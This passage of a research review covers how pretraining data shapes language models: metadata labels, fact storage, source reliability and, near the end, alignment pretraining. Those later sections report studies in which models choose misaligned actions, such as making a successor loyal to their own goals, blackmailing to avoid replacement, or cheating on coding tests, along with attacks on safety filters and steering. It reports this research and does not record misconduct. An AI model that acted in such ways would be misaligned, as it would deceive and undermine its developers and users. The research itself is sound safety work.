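The parameters are the same in all three rows, so the extra 6.2 points on CommonsenseQA must come from knowledge that the model already had but did not use when given the question alone. Invented addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com also helped. With five worked examples before each question, they raised the model's average over the ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2, but raised a standard model's average by only 0.1. The effect is probably smaller with worked examples because they already show what kind of text should follow.

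Labels can also change the tone of a model's writing. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 passages from each of two models, one trained with labels and one without, and scored them with a program that detects toxic comments. Starting the prompt with "en.wikipedia.org" lowered the toxicity of both models' output, and lowered it much more for the model trained with labels.

If a label's effect is too weak, a developer can exaggerate it. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, run the model with and without the label and combine the scores that it gives each possible next token:

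score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary labelled output, and they used 1.5. Suppose only two words are possible and the label raises the probability of one of them from 0.20 to 0.40. With γ at 1.5, it rises to 0.52 instead. This method requires running the model twice for every token, and the results are no longer probabilities that the model learned from data.

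### Meaningless labels

To test whether the model needs to understand the addresses, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, so that every page from the same site began with the same string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average was again 56.7. The strings only indicate which pages belong together, so grouping the pages seems to be enough. Readable labels are still more practical, because nobody could guess which random string to put before a trivia question.

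The groups need to be reasonably specific. Labels that kept only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave a score of 56.2. Keeping only the most common addresses, which covered 42 percent of the text, and marking the rest "unknown" gave 56.4, so the labels for small sites contribute something too. Topics written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6, but producing them took about 1,500 chip-hours, as much as training the model itself.

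Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A model might discover which sources are useful and learn more from them, in effect adjusting the mixture weights for itself. Or the labels might just help it organise what it learns, without any notion of which sources are good. The random strings do not decide between these, because a model can learn that pages under a particular string are useful without being able to read the string. (Labels can also affect which facts a model stores, which is a separate question.)

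### Which labels help

Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL then compared several kinds of label on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages chosen for their educational value. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They left the label empty on a random tenth of the text throughout training instead of using a cooldown, so every saved copy of the model works without labels.

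*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025) compared labels for training documents and found that only full web addresses helped. They raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8, and the model trained with them reached the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Models trained with quality scores averaged 46.6, and those trained with topic and format labels averaged 46.7. Adding a quality score to the address removed the benefit, and the average fell to 46.1.

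Six months later, some of the same researchers changed their minds and made the labels more detailed in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). The old quality label had only three values because FineWeb-Edu leaves out pages that score below 3 out of 5. To make it finer, they kept another digit of the score. They also replaced a fixed list of 576 combinations of topic and format with free-form descriptions written by a language model. In further runs, they moved the labels to the end of the text.

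| Label | Score with label before the text | Score with label after the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three values | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, with an extra digit | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

They conclude that detail makes a label before the text useful. That fits each pair of rows, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the detailed quality score has only a few dozen values and helped, while the fixed list of topics and formats has 576 and did not. What the documents in each group have in common must matter as well as the number of groups.

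The differences are also small. The standard model's scores are identical on every test in both papers, so they appear to come from a single run, while the scores for the successful labels are averages over three runs. The 0.4-point difference between 46.7 and 47.1 may not mean much. The gain from web addresses is easier to believe because it is a full point and a different group also found it on different data.

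A label after the text comes too late to help the model predict the document. The training program keeps the loss on the label, so the model has to infer the source or quality from the text. With free descriptions, the best of these labels, a model matched the standard one after 80 billion tokens. The detailed quality score did worse in this position than the three-value one. The model predicted both digits of the detailed score accurately, but the researchers suspect that learning to do so came at the expense of other skills.

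Combining two good labels worked no better than using one. A model with both addresses and detailed quality scores learned faster at first but finished at about the level of a model with no labels. The May paper suggests that different labels divide the corpus in conflicting ways, though neither paper tests this directly.

The EPFL researchers also could not reproduce the benefit of ending with a cooldown. Their version scored 46.7, the same as a model trained without labels. They point out that they used a different corpus, model and testing program. Since Gao and colleagues found only a small difference between a cooldown and mixing in unlabelled text throughout, a team might reasonably start with the mixture.

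*Beyond URLs* trained small classifiers to identify a document's quality, topic or author from a model's internal activity after it had read up to 100 tokens. The classifiers did better on models trained with labels than on the standard model, which supports the idea that labels help a model organise what it learns. But some of the gain may not depend on the information in the labels. Putting the same five blank tokens before 90 percent of sequences raised the average to 47.1, even though identical tokens can't group documents. The model apparently learned to use these tokens, because it attended less to one of the five when the text was of high quality.

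Attention can also be a poor guide to which parts of a label help. Within an address, the models attended mostly to "https://", but training with that part alone gave a score of 46.6, no better than training without labels. The site name alone gave 47.2 and the rest of the address 46.9, so neither accounts for the full benefit. The rest of the address often repeats the page's title, so the model can copy words from it. This copying probably explains why loss fell faster with full addresses, and it makes training loss a poor way to compare labels.

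### When labels hurt

A model without a label has to infer the source from the text. If f stands for the source, its prediction is

P(next token | text) = Σ_f P(next token | text, f) · P(f | text)

Suppose that a word has a probability of 0.8 in a Wikipedia article and 0.2 in a Reddit post. A model that assigns a 90 percent probability to the source being Wikipedia and 10 percent to Reddit gives the word a probability of 0.74. If it assigns 50 percent to each, the word's probability is 0.50. Training on labelled documents prepares a model well to predict text from a known source but poorly to recognise the source, because the label already identifies it.

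*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) measured this drawback with artificial languages. A program built each sentence in five steps, expanding every symbol into two or three others. At each step it used one of two sets of rules, so there were 32 possible grammars. The labels revealed the choice of rules at none, one, three or all five of the steps, and half of the sentences had blanks instead of labels. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

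| Steps revealed by the labels | Correct after 5 symbols (%) | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| 1 | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| 3 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| 5 | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

After five symbols, the models with the most detailed labels almost always failed, and classifiers that read their internal activity could identify the grammar no better than chance. The gap had largely closed after 50 to 100 symbols. This also fits the better classifier results in *Beyond URLs*, where the classifiers mostly used the model's state after a fairly long stretch of text.

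The failure did not show in the models' losses, which without labels differed by no more than 0.0005 at any position that Higuchi and colleagues measured. Part of the reason may be that the test is strict and counts a sentence as wrong if even one symbol is wrong.

The same effect is much milder in real text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with web addresses beat the standard one by 1.1 points when five worked examples came before each question, but by only 0.2 without them. It probably avoided the worse performance that the artificial languages might lead us to expect because even a short English question reveals a good deal about where it might have come from.

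Higuchi and colleagues advise against labels that reveal much more than a typical prompt would. The other remedy is to supply a label when using the model, which greatly reduced their models' loss. This makes most sense when the right answer depends on the source. "Who is the president?" has different answers in different countries and years, and the user's intended country and year aren't clear from the question. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text, found that including source and location labels during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit over adding them only at the time of use. The web address probably provided most of the information, since it often identifies both the country and the newspaper.

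### Labels for unwanted text

Developers used labels to control a model's output before they used them to save data. In 2019, Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues built CTRL, a model trained on documents that began with "control codes", such as the source, so that a user could pick a code to get text of that kind. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used labels for quality in a method called conditional training. They scored pieces of pretraining text according to human preferences, marked each piece as good or bad, and then asked the trained model for good text. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that conditional training reduced undesirable output, even with prompts designed to provoke it, and preserved performance on other tasks.

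Labelling lets the team keep the bad text. The model still learns from it, but with a label that the developer will never supply when the model is used. Inoculation prompts do something similar in fine-tuning, using an ordinary instruction instead of a label. However, Korbak's models had only about 100 million parameters.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and inserted a warning tag only into the unsafe ones, at random positions amounting to 5 percent of the text's length. Unlike a masked source label, the tag counts towards the loss, because the method depends on the model being able to predict it.

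When the model writes, the program keeps several candidate continuations. At each step it extends them all and checks the probability that the warning tag would come next. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps those of the rest to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model's own predictions of the tag therefore filter its output, but the program has to generate many candidates for one answer.

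The researchers also made other changes to the pretraining data, adding them one at a time. They gave each model the same safety training, fine-tuned it on harmless school mathematics, and then counted how many harmful requests it fulfilled.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8 |
| With unsafe pages rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6 |
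| With refusals of harmful requests | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons | 20.0 |
| Full method, including tags | 8.4 |

After safety training but before training on mathematics, all the models looked nearly perfect, so a team that tested them only at that stage would have seen no reason to address safety in pretraining. The tags and the search that uses them account for the last 11.6 points. A model trained with the tags only during fine-tuning still fulfilled about 30 percent of harmful requests. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that tags must be introduced early, but the comparison model apparently had ordinary pretraining data, so some of the difference probably comes from the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons.

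Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained the same kind of model on safe pages only until they introduced the whole set of changes, either at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent or never. Starting immediately usually gave the safest answers with the tag-based search, but with ordinary generation, models did best when the changes came after 20 or 60 percent. An earlier start also gives a model more of the new data, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing itself seems to matter.

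In one exception to this pattern, models that had started at 20 or 60 percent resisted far better than those that had started immediately when attackers optimised a string of characters to defeat the tag-based search. The best starting point therefore depends on how the developer will generate answers and which attacks matter most. An early start did help with general knowledge, with those models scoring 12.7 percent on trivia questions, compared with 6.0 percent for models that saw only safe pages.

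### Labels that a prompt cannot overwrite

A label at the start of a prompt is just more text, and later text can outweigh it. After a few sentences in the style of Reddit, a model may continue as if the document came from Reddit, even if the label names another source. Castillo and colleagues therefore deliver labels through a separate part of the network, which the part that generates text can read from but can't change.

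One group of researchers used labels that describe content in more detail than a source or a quality grade. They ran the training text through an existing model and used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable features. Removing poor and redundant features left a vocabulary of 844 labels. Each stretch of about 256 tokens has its own set of labels, which can mark a feature as present or absent. The researchers also spliced documents together so that the preceding text would be a less reliable guide to what came next and the model being trained would have to use the labels. When nobody supplies labels, the trained model predicts its own for each new stretch.

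They steered the resulting model, which has about 3 billion parameters, towards 50 different concepts, while another language model searched for text that would make it drop them. The model kept 92 percent of its original score for expressing the concepts. Two stronger models of similar size, which received the concept as an ordinary instruction, kept 26 and 19 percent. Part of that difference comes from training, because an older model fine-tuned to follow such instructions kept 85 percent. However, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning made the older model drop 21 of the 47 concepts it had been successfully steered towards, compared with 2 of 37 for the model with separate labels.

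A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the design itself makes the difference. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter model with separate labels and an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data. After the attacks, the model with separate labels scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concepts, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

The protection covers only attacks that arrive through the text. An attacker who could write directly into the larger model's internal layers removed most of the steering. That model also scored 35.0 percent on the MMLU exam, against 38.6 for the older model. The researchers attribute the lower score to training on the same 54-billion-token corpus nearly ten times. They repeated the data because labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining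 run, whereas a page's web address is available without any labelling.

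## Which facts a model stores, and what it records about where they came from

Labels help a model tell one kind of text from another, but any large corpus contains more facts than a model can store. Researchers can't easily learn which facts a model stores by studying web text, because nobody knows exactly how often a given fact appears in it. Many therefore invent facts, add each one to the training text a known number of times, and then test which ones the model has learned.

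### Exposures and wordings

An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, whatever the wording. If 20 documents each give the date of a battle once and training makes four passes over them, the date has 80 exposures. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier work in which each exposure slightly raised the probability the model assigned to the fact, and the gain faded unless another exposure followed.

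Small models need hundreds of exposures to a fact to learn it reliably. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models with 360 million parameters on text that included invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Such a model is unlikely to learn a fact that appears in only one obscure document, since a few passes over the document add only a few exposures.

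Even 1,000 exposures to a fact may be of little use if the wording never changes. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked them about the other half.

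| Biographies of each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7 |
| One wording, in one random order | 4.4 |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, with the facts always in the same order | 41 |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6 |

The models in the top row could recite the biographies almost perfectly. Using a larger model and 1,350 passes over the text did not fix the problem. When the employer always comes fifth, a model can learn to predict it from the four sentences before it, without connecting it to the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this with classifiers that tried to identify the employer from a model's internal activity just after the name. The classifiers succeeded only 2 percent of the time when the model had trained on single biographies, but almost always when it had trained on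 five shuffled versions.

Adding varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about others who had only one biography each. Mixing the questions and answers about some of the people into pretraining raised accuracy on the rest to 86.6 percent, even when each person had only one biography.

### Questions in an unfamiliar form

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) investigated why a model can store a fact but fail to produce it. They taught two copies of a 410-million-parameter model the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

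Afterwards, both copies completed statements about the new capitals almost perfectly. The next test used list entries such as "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen. The copy trained only on statements was never right, and the other was right 97.7 percent of the time.

The failing copy had the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that a statement produces, its accuracy on list entries rose from zero to 96.3 percent. Training four times as long on the statements made no difference, but earlier practice with other forms helped, even if every country in that practice had the wrong capital (63.9 percent) or the facts were about currencies (90.0 percent). The practice did not carry over to every form, however. The copy that had seen five forms completed "X's capital is" correctly only 16.5 percent of the time.

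Real documents are harder to learn from than a list of capitals. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent for their models to have seen. They used other language models to rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a set of questions and answers. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model after it resumed pretraining with one of these kinds of text. Every run that included text about the documents used the same amount of it.

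| Text about the 36 documents | Facts they state (%) | Conclusions that follow from them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Originals only | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and new formats | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| New formats only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The result for stated facts is surprising because the new formats contain the exact phrases in the answers less often than the originals do. The model trained only on new formats was worse at predicting those phrases word for word, so it seems to have learned the content at the expense of the wording. Paraphrases had almost no effect here, and Lee and colleagues found that they help only when batches are small. A model with one billion parameters gained little from the new formats.

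Repeating a single statement also tends to leave a model with a vague grasp of it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained that way scored 26 to 28 points higher when approximately correct answers counted as correct. The gap came mostly from questions that required them to apply a fact or combine it with another. A team with one good document about an important subject will probably get more from training on explanations and worked questions than from repeating the original.

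### Capacity and low-value text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. A birth city drawn from 200 possibilities carries log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and a whole invented biography carries 47.6. Models with up to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store about 3.8 million of these biographies, including the people's names. Having another model write each biography in 40 different ways barely changed the capacity.

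These models were trained only on useful biographies. In another experiment, useful biographies made up only an eighth of the tokens. The rest described 100 million other people, so many that the same person rarely appeared twice. The table compares how much the models stored from the useful biographies with how much they stored after 100 exposures to those biographies and no other text.

| Other seven eighths of the text | Exposures to each useful fact | Knowledge stored (%) |
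|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| People who rarely reappear | 100 | 5 |
| People who rarely reappear | 300 | 33 |
| People who rarely reappear | 1,000 | 77 |
| People who rarely reappear, with a label on the useful text | 100 | 50 |
| People who rarely reappear, with a label on the useful text | 300 | 100 |
| The same 1,000 people over and over | 100 | 100 |

The low-value text cut the stored knowledge by a factor of 20. More exposures recovered much of it, but the run with 1,000 exposures took 80 times as long as the run without the low-value text. It still stored less than half of the about 2 bits per parameter that 1,000 exposures give without that text.

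The label was a single special token at the start of each useful biography, with no explanation of its meaning. It helped because a model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by storing facts about people who will appear again. Without a label, nothing distinguishes a new name that will appear a hundred times from one that will appear once, so updates about people who never appear again disturb what the model has stored about the others. With a label, the model can learn to recall details about labeled people and guess typical details for everyone else.

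The last row fits this explanation. The biographies of a thousand people take up almost none of the model's capacity, and once the model has learned them, they produce only small updates. A web corpus with labels on every site is much messier, and metadata conditioning has brought smaller gains there.

### Critical mixture weights

A model can keep learning from ordinary web text almost indefinitely, which it cannot do with those throwaway biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with invented biographies and found that recall did not rise smoothly with the biographies' share of the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, learned almost none of the 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25 percent of the mixture or less. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only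 above 30 percent. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from close to zero when the biographies' share was 30 percent to 80 percent when it was 40 percent. Accuracy jumped in the same way when the researchers kept the share fixed and made the model larger.

Longer training barely helped when biographies had a low weight in the mixture. At 20 percent, the smaller model saw each person about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still recalled almost nothing. The number of exposures needed to learn a fact from biographies alone can therefore be far too low when they are mixed with other data.

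Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing the model to a knapsack, with limited room that goes to whatever lowers the loss most. Suppose that the biographies have weight r, that each fact has frequency p within them, and that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α. Using one more bit of capacity for biographies lowers the total loss by r·p. Using it for web text lowers the loss by (1 − r)·αA/M^(α+1). An ideal learner therefore stores biographies only if

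r·p > (1 − r)·αA / M^(α+1)

The facts in the invented biographies are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same point. As a model grows, extra capacity improves its predictions of web text less, so rarer facts become worth storing. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should then fall in proportion to 1/M^(α+1). The researchers predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15. With the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

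Real domains rarely show such a clean jump, because their facts differ in frequency and difficulty. But each fact may still have its own threshold, and a domain near the limit will tend to lose its rarer facts first. In three families of published models, larger models could reliably recall facts that were too obscure for smaller ones, as judged by visits to Wikipedia pages.

### A domain just below the threshold

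Suppose a domain of equally frequent facts needs a weight r of 30 percent for a model to learn it, but the team can give it only 25 percent. The ratio r/(1 − r) is then 1/3 instead of 3/7, so each fact must be 9/7 times as frequent within the domain. The team can do this by discarding two ninths of the facts at random. In the ideal case, a model that would have learned none of the facts then learns the remaining 78 percent. A model about 22 percent larger would also reach the threshold with all the facts. In practice, the team would want some margin in both cases.

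Discarding good data improved accuracy in an experiment by Gu and colleagues. They trained a 410-million-parameter model on data about random subsets of 1.28 million people, then measured its accuracy on the full set. Accuracy was 23.5 percent when they kept a quarter of the people and 39.8 percent when they kept 56 percent, but it fell back almost to zero when they kept 62.5 percent.

Shortening the text can also help a model learn more facts, without removing anyone from the data. The researchers supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with brief entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept the domain's total weight at 10 percent. When the added entries amounted to 30 percent of the original tokens, a model learned about 20 times as many facts.

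Thresholds are also a problem for teams that choose domain weights with small proxy models. If the measured exponent held over such a wide range, the minimum frequency for learning a fact would be about 500 times as high for a 30-million-parameter proxy as for a 7-billion-parameter model. A domain of rare facts could look worthless in every trial and get almost no weight, even though the full model would have learned those facts. A team that cares about such a domain should set a minimum weight for it or test it on a larger model.

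### Implicit meta-learning

A source can also be useful because it agrees with the rest of the corpus. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that has seen one source prove reliable and another unreliable learns more from later documents by the reliable one.

Researchers gave 4,000 famous people random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training documents were definitions, which linked an alias to a name, and others were questions and answers that used only the alias. Each definition began with one of two random strings: a reliable one, used when the definition matched the answers elsewhere in the data, or an unreliable one, used when it didn't. For example, a definition with the unreliable string might link an alias to Socrates, while the answers described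 someone who had lived in Britain.

The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on this mixture. They then trained it on definitions of new aliases, without any questions, and asked it about the people behind those aliases. The model answered in line with a definition more often when that definition had come with the reliable string. The paper calls the differences, averaged over 20 runs, "small but significant". The gap was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss was about the same for both kinds of definition, so it would not have revealed the effect.

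The effect depended on how well the strings predicted reliability. Strings that accompanied true definitions half the time made no difference. When the reliable string accompanied true definitions 95 percent of the time, the model took up false definitions with that string more than true ones with the other. The effect first became noticeable in models with about one billion parameters. It weakened with larger batches, though these also made the model's answers worse in general.

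The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source rather than to trust the reliable one, at least on the direct question about names. On that question, definitions with a completely new string did better than those with the reliable string. But when the researchers trained on everything together instead of in two stages, definitions with the reliable string did better.

The paper offers a partial explanation. After the first stage, the gradient from a definition with the reliable string was more closely aligned with the gradients from questions about the same person, so learning the definition also moved the model towards the matching answers. The paper does not establish why training produces this alignment.

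Real web pages don't come with random strings that perfectly separate true from false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) provides a more realistic test by training models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. Whether the documents attributed the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody had no strong effect on what the models believed. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat, but consistency between the documents mattered more. These results suggest that a team can't rely on a model to discount bad sources by itself.

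### Traces of training order

A model also keeps some record of when it learned about a subject. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. Each dataset had the same kinds of questions about different people, who were identified by random aliases. They then gave the model a new question about every alias, recorded its activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads), and averaged these for each dataset.

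In a suitable projection, the six averages lay close to a straight line, in the order of training. The lines from four separate runs were roughly parallel, which suggests that the direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning. A simple classifier could tell people in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for people it had not trained on. Adjacent datasets were harder to tell apart.

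The researchers also trained a model on two datasets, one after the other, and then taught it to say which one an alias came from. It was right for 79.8 percent of held-out aliases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model can therefore use information about which dataset an alias came from when it is trained to do so, but nobody has shown that models use this information without that training.

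A dataset's position on the line depends on how much the model trained on it as well as how recently. Training on an old dataset again moved it to the recent end, and training for 15 passes instead of five also moved a dataset in that direction. Thirty more passes over all six datasets shuffled together reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 63 percent but didn't remove the signal. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained little of the signal.

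The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, artificial aliases and separate stages of fine-tuning. With more natural aliases and more varied sentences, the classifier's accuracy was closer to 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled the data from the start, the classifier did no better than chance, so ordinary shuffled pretraining may leave no comparable trace. The trace is also weak for individual documents. Classifiers identified which stage had contained a particular training question only about 60 percent of the time, and even that signal disappeared with shuffled training.

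### Tracing an answer to its documents

A model stores no usable list of its sources, so anyone tracing an answer has to work from the training data. The simplest method is to search it for the answer's wording. Infini-gram, a public tool, indexes every position in a corpus and counts exact matches for any sequence of tokens in about 30 milliseconds. It covers the main pretraining data of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia.

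*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses the tool to count copies of sentences. Each count is a minimum because a curly quotation mark or a moved line break changes the tokens, so the search misses that copy. The index also leaves out the last stage of OLMo-2's pretraining. A count of zero may mean that the search failed, so each batch of searches begins with a phrase from Jane Austen that is certainly in the corpus. If that phrase's count is zero, the program doesn't save the results.

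Searching for names, by contrast, overcounts how often a model sees a fact, because a page can mention a person without stating that fact. This may be why studies of natural text suggest slower learning than controlled experiments do.

Influence estimates try to measure a document's effect without relying on shared words. If g(x) is the gradient of the loss on document x, and g(y) is the gradient of the loss on an answer y, then a plain gradient step on x with learning rate η changes the loss on y by about

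−η · g(x)·g(y)

A large positive product means the document made the answer more probable. More elaborate estimates add up these effects over training or correct for interactions between parameters. The calculation assumes small steps. It also needs a lot of memory, because each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. For models with over a billion parameters, Krasheninnikov and colleagues could keep only a few gradients in memory at once, so they compared each definition only with its own questions. For a corpus of billions of documents, any such method has to compress the gradients or first narrow the search.

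An exact match can show that the words were in the training data, and an influence score can help identify documents to examine, but neither proves that the model would have answered differently without a given document. The documents that affected the answer may not contain it, since Jang and colleagues improved recall of capitals by training on currencies. A search for matching text would never find those documents, although an influence estimate might. The direct test is to retrain without the suspected documents, but when a fact appears hundreds of times in training, leaving out one appearance will usually change very little.

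## Adding or removing documents to change how a model behaves

Retraining a model without certain documents is a good way to find out whether a whole class of documents affects behaviour, though it takes a lot of computation to trace a single fact this way. Some of the most direct experiments concern text about AI. The web contains a lot of it, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on models that might deceive their developers. A model that has learned from such text to predict that AI systems behave badly might behave badly when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people who build or use the model.

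### Training on stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model had the ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove text about AI and about hostile machines in fiction, 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The last two had the ordinary data plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total. AI systems took misaligned actions in one set of synthetic documents and behaved well in the other, often after considering and rejecting a misaligned action.

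The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. A language model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. It drew 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources, and the researchers used these to generate their synthetic documents, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers generated no documents from them.

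| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned documents added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned documents added | 9 | 6 |

The article questions alone would prove little, because the last two models had read thousands of stories about each situation in the test. The textbook questions are more informative. Aligned documents helped just as much on these, but misaligned documents made no difference, so there is little evidence that extra stories about bad AI make a model worse in general. The model that saw little text about AI provides better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, since it made about half as many misaligned choices on the textbook questions as the ordinary model. But the blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the data, and losing other content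 in those documents may have contributed to this difference.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. This is likely because the aligned documents showed how an AI system should act in such situations, while the filtered model had seen almost nothing about that.

The model trained with aligned documents also scored lower on general tests after post-training, averaging 45 percent across seven tests, compared with 49 percent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues describe this drop as minor, but the score fell by 11 points on each of two tests, one of easy science questions and one of common sense about physical objects. They trained each version only once, using about 20,000 chip-hours per run, so part of the drop may be chance.

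### After post-training

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, first supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Both stages included safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices on 34 percent of the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with aligned documents.

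The model trained on misaligned documents was better than the ordinary model, though worse than the one trained with aligned documents. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But timing seems to matter, because misaligned documents caused lasting harm in some runs that introduced them late.

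In these later experiments, the researchers used only about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. Before post-training, late documents of either kind had a larger effect than documents spread through the whole run. After post-training, the model trained on aligned documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model trained on them only at the end. A team can therefore get most of the benefit with a tenth of the documents and without pretraining a new model.

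The model that had seen aligned documents throughout made slightly more misaligned choices after post-training. The researchers attribute this to the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly dealt with harmful requests from users and rarely with deception or power-seeking by the model. Aligned documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

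### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported how the same documents affected a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents and another on the same number of tokens of misaligned documents, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

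The three models ranked in the expected order on the two-choice questions, but the differences between them were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and all three mostly chose the aligned action. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

OpenAI then ran seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception, and another gave the model a strong incentive to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model with aligned documents and the model with misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The model with aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every test, both models did at least as well as the copy with neither kind of document.

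The agent tests, in which the models acted with some independence, showed no clear pattern either. They included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model with aligned documents did best on two of these tests and worst on another, and the three averages did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents about either good or bad AI make the subject more prominent in the model, which then learns good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. That would also fit the surprising result for the post-trained model in *Alignment Pretraining*. Another possibility is that such documents make models better at recognising tests, which OpenAI did not check.

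### Why the two results differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar to o4-mini |
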